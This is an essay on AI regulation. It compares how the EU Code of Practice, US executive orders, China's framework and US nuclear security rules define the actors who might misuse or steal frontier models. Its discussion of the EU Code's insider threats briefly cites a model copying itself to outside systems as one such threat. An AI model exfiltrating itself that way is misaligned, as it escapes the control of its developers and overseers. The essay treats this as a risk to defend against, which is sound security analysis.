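President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, described the actor by skill. A model could count as a "dual-use foundation model" by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). This wording makes clear that the person receiving help is not an expert, which SB 53's "expert-level assistance" leaves open. The order doesn't specify the field of expertise, so a chemist trying to grow a virus might also be a non-expert.

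Help for non-experts was only one of three examples in the order, so a model that helped experts could also have met the definition. The cyber example mentioned a "wide range" of targets but didn't specify an attacker. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so the developer couldn't argue that non-experts would be unable to get past the safeguards. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

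China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 describes the misuser by ideology. China's most influential AI standards body released it in September 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which lists CBRN misuse among the areas where the framework has advanced since the previous year's version. A passage that China Daily quotes warns that "extremists or terrorists" could use AI to acquire know-how and even to make and use weapons. Read literally, this excludes state weapons programmes and extortionists who only want money. The passage implies that the extremists or terrorists don't yet have the know-how, but it doesn't otherwise indicate how skilled they are.

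The current US order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, sets a threshold that does not specify who might misuse a model. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The Director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models".

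Other parts of that order mention people who might do harm. Its statement of policy refers to "adversaries" who might steal American intellectual property, and another section directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against "anyone" who uses AI to break into computers. A prosecutor doesn't need a profile of the likely offender, because the case begins after somebody has acted, but a developer assessing a model before release has to imagine who the offender might be.

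The order also doesn't let developers set the threshold, so a company can't avoid it by assuming a weaker attacker. But taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory licence for new models. Companies that take part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, and because the benchmarking is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it measures what a model does alone or what it helps a person do.

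### How the EU Code defines a thief

The EU Code does not define "malicious actors", but it is much more exact about people who might steal a model. Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to write a Security Goal that specifies the threat actors its security must protect against, including "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and "other expected threat actors".

In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define non-state external threats as hostile operations by non-state actors with these features:

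- Skill and number: they are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals.
- Time and money: they spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation.
- Starting point: they already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target organisation.

The figures are reasonably consistent. Ten people working for six months do five person-years of work, so the budget allows at most €200,000 per person per year, and less if the team has other costs. That could describe a well-paid criminal team. "Several months" is less precise, since ten people can do three times as much work in nine months as in three. "Roughly comparable" makes this more a measure of capacity than a headcount, so four hackers who used AI tools to do the work of ten should count.

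Under the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so a signatory must plan for an outsider at least as strong as this one. It must also plan for stronger ones if it expects them, based on what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. The Code doesn't define "other expected threat actors", so each signatory has to judge whether a foreign intelligence service is one.

The definition of insider threats covers hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks. It does not specify the attacker's budget or headcount. Its examples include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies itself to outside systems.

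Even without numbers, this definition makes some actors hard to exclude. The Code gives a senior researcher as an example, so a signatory that excluded sophisticated insiders from its Security Goal, as Anthropic did from its own security standard in 2025, would have to explain how it could leave that researcher out.

The definitions matter in practice because signatories must either adopt the security measures in Appendix 4 or find alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The measures against insiders include background checks, staff training and isolating models so that they can't copy themselves. These duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would have little reason to steal it.

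The Code is fairly loosely tied to RAND, whose classes of attacker also appear in Google DeepMind's framework. A signatory must describe in its model report how its protections meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with standards or guidance such as RAND's report on securing model weights. RAND grades security in levels, but the Code doesn't require a company to reach any particular one. The attackers the Code specifies are the ten-person team and the insiders.

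### Why a misuser is harder to define

The Code doesn't explain why it specifies a thief's budget but not a misuser's. The drafters dropped a common scale for risk tiers because they wanted flexibility. They may have left malicious actors undefined for the same reason, but that doesn't explain why they allowed less flexibility over thieves.

A similar definition of a misuser would be fairly easy to write. An invented example is "roughly comparable to one biology graduate who spends six months and up to €50,000, can rent a laboratory, and has never worked on weapons". An evaluator could recruit volunteers who fit this description but did not intend to misuse a model.

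A law on misuse would need to define several actors, although a single attacker can serve as a minimum standard for security. Outside attackers on a computer system can be roughly ranked by strength, so a company that can keep out ten professionals can usually keep out two amateurs. Misusers can't be reliably ranked this way, because a model can help a graduate but not a specialist, or the reverse.

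The Code already describes more than one attacker where attackers can't be ranked simply by strength. A disgruntled engineer with a password might get past defences that would stop the ten professionals, and the Security Goal has to cover both.

### Attackers in US nuclear law

The most detailed official description of an attacker is in US nuclear regulations, not AI law. Since 1979, these regulations have contained two "design basis threats". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule* explains that these are general descriptions of the adversaries a site's protection must defeat "with high assurance". One covers radiological sabotage, the other covers the theft of nuclear material, and their wording is almost the same.

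The current text, *Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, describes attackers who are well trained, including in military skills, and "willing to kill or be killed". They know enough to find the equipment or places they need. An insider may join the violence, disable alarms or only pass on information. The attackers carry suitable weapons, including automatic ones with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and can travel by land or water. Sites must also prepare for an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and a cyberattack, although some licensees are exempt from the parts about vehicles.

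The regulation doesn't specify the number of attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission removed its earlier references to "several persons" and a "small group" as "highly subjective" (*Design Basis Threat*, 2007). It replaced them with four ways to attack: one group through one entrance, several groups through several entrances, groups together with individuals, or individuals separately. It noted that splitting up doesn't always help the attackers, so a site that could defeat one arrangement might lose to another. An AI law that listed several misusers would address the same kind of problem.

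Specific details, such as weapons and ammunition, are in restricted documents that only people with clearance and a need to know may read. The commission reviews threats regularly and can update these documents without amending the regulation, as long as the changes stay within the regulation's wording. To set the size of the attacking force, the commission statistically analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks. It also studied attacks on protected sites and terrorists' training manuals.

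Congress also helped shape this description in 2005, when it ordered the commission to revise the threats and to consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams and help from several employees. Congress didn't require the commission to put any of these factors in the regulation. The commission, which had access to intelligence, decided how to describe the threats.

The commission limited the attackers to those a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against. This left out attacks from the air, which it considered the responsibility of the military and other federal agencies. It had already excluded "enemies of the state", mainly foreign military forces, in a 1967 rule. Of the 919 public comments it received, about 820 asked it to consider shields against aircraft.

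This limit makes sense for guards but wouldn't suit AI misuse. A power company can't be expected to fight off an army, whereas a developer can refuse to help a foreign weapons programme. The nuclear comparison fits model theft better, because there a company has to repel an attacker. Similar reasoning might explain why the only outside thief defined in the Code is a non-state one, though its drafters don't give that reason.

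The table shows how much each text specifies about the actor. None of the texts states a baseline for what a misuser could do without AI.

| Text | Skill | Money and equipment | Number of people | Intent or motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct (CBRN) | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank; accidents also count |
| Executive Order 14110 (CBRN) | Non-expert | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| China's Framework 2.0 (weapons) | Blank | Blank | Blank | Extremist or terrorist |
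| Executive Order 14409 (threshold) | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| EU Code (outside thief) | Experienced professionals | Up to €1 million, plus existing infrastructure | Equivalent to about ten | Hostile |
| US nuclear rule | Well trained, with knowledge of the site | Automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles | Restricted | Willing to kill or be killed |

### The case for a definition in law

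Risk tiers in the Code's second version were meant to be comparable across companies. A shared definition of the actor would help a regulator compare two companies' results for the same kind of graduate, but only if both companies used the same baseline. A useful definition would therefore have to include the baseline too. SB 53's exclusion for public information specifies only part of that baseline.

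Enforcement is another reason to define the actor. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI's thresholds to be externally enforceable. Currently, California's Attorney General has no clear case against a company just because its thresholds cover only novices. If the law listed both novices and specialists, a company that left specialists out would be in breach.

People who commented on the nuclear rule made a related demand for a clear boundary between the attackers a plant had to defeat and those the government would handle. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that a set boundary was "neither possible nor desirable", and that "detailed, prescriptive criteria would be unduly restrictive". Yet it kept a legally binding description of the attackers, and it tests plants with mock assaults. Its experience supports a definition that is specific enough to test against but leaves finer details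 to guidance.

A legal definition would also make it harder for a company to weaken its own tiers, because the company couldn't reword a statute. Anthropic could now reword CB-2 without a regulator's permission. In the nuclear case, an advocacy group called the Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned the commission in 2004 to assume stronger attackers, including changes to their number, capabilities and willingness to die. The commission granted parts of the petition. People outside an AI company have no formal way to request changes to its thresholds.

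Critics can object that a regulator may also choose a weak attacker. The nuclear industry argued that plants shouldn't have to defend against more than a private company could reasonably be asked to handle, and the commission's own test is very similar. Some commenters suspected that the test was based on cost. The commission denied this, and acknowledged that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate. If the law defines the attacker, an official makes the choice instead of the company, though companies may still influence the official. But the official has to consult the public and answer objections, which Anthropic didn't have to do before it changed CB-2.

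### The case for leaving the choice to developers

Supporters of discretion argue that the evidence changes too fast for legislation. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing some testing rules from its policy, and the G7 countries call their code a "living document" because the technology evolves quickly.

The history of nuclear regulation gives this argument some support. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the commission took more than 19 months to order plants to prepare for stronger attackers, and the revised regulation took effect only in April 2007. Anthropic described the actor in its upper biological threshold in three different ways between March 2025 and May 2026. A legislature that had adopted the first description might still have been debating the second when Anthropic moved to the third.

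However, some parts of a definition go out of date faster than others. A description of the actor, such as "a biology graduate with €50,000", needs little change when a new model comes out. The baseline changes faster because the graduate may have better tools, and the tests also change faster. Legislators could describe the actor in the law and leave the rest to guidance that an agency can update, as the nuclear commission does.

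The EU's AI Office may already be able to describe the malicious actors it expects companies to consider without amending the Code. In recital (i), signatories accept that they should interpret the Code in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. New York's Department of Financial Services could try something similar under its rulemaking power, while California would probably need a new statute.

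Another argument for discretion is that models differ. The Code's drafters favoured flexibility over tiers, and under the final text scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. A list of people who might misuse a model's knowledge of biology would be of little use for a model that excels at hacking but knows hardly any biology.

Nuclear plants also differ, but each designs a defence for its own site against the same assumed attackers. An AI developer could likewise test its model against a common set of actors in whatever way suited the model. If the model knew hardly any biology, a short test should be enough to show that it would not help any of the actors who might misuse biology. The law could also exempt some models, just as the nuclear rule exempts some sites from planning for vehicle bombs.

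Secrecy is a more serious concern. The nuclear commission won't publish the number of attackers or the size of the vehicle bombs, since terrorists could learn from these figures what they would need to beat a plant's defences. An AI law that described exactly which people and equipment were close to producing a weapon could cause similar problems. A general description, such as "biology graduates", is much less sensitive because it gives those people no useful information. The most dangerous details could go into restricted guidance.

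Outsiders can't judge restricted guidance. Some commenters complained that nuclear plants didn't have to withstand as many attackers as the 19 who took part in the September 2001 attacks. The commission answered that one government report had treated the attacks as four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted them as a single act by four teams. The commission wouldn't publish the number it had chosen, so the public couldn't compare it with 19. An AI law should keep the actor's training and approximate budget public, because hiding them would create the same problem for little gain in safety.

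Companies may also ignore any actor the law doesn't list. The people who asked for protection from aircraft worried about such a gap. The commission admitted that its assumed attackers don't represent the worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. It added that it was confident guards would respond to any threat, even one beyond the official description.

That answer is less reassuring for AI. Guards can see an unexpected attacker at the gate, but a developer that never tested its model with specialists may not find out that the model helps them. A law's wording would have to address this, and the Security Goal shows how. It names the attackers every company must consider and then adds "other expected threat actors", so the list is a minimum. A law that mentioned only the "non-experts" of Executive Order 14110, without that order's "such as by", would invite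 companies to consider no one else.

The arguments for discretion are strong against a single, detailed and closed definition, but much weaker against a short list of actors that everyone must consider. For biological and chemical weapons, the list could start with a beginner copying a known weapon, a trained specialist making a known weapon more effectively, and a well-funded team designing a new one. The second entry would cover the experienced chemist who falls between Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers. Each entry would need a level of training, a rough budget and a baseline. A capability test like the one in Executive Order 14409 may be enough for cyberattacks that a model carries out alone, so a list would be needed mainly for attacks that people direct.

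Even then, developers would decide how much help is too much. Only a fixed threshold would remove that choice. Of the AI texts discussed here, only Executive Order 14409 has the government set a capability threshold. The government sets it in secret, only for cyber capabilities and only for companies that volunteer.
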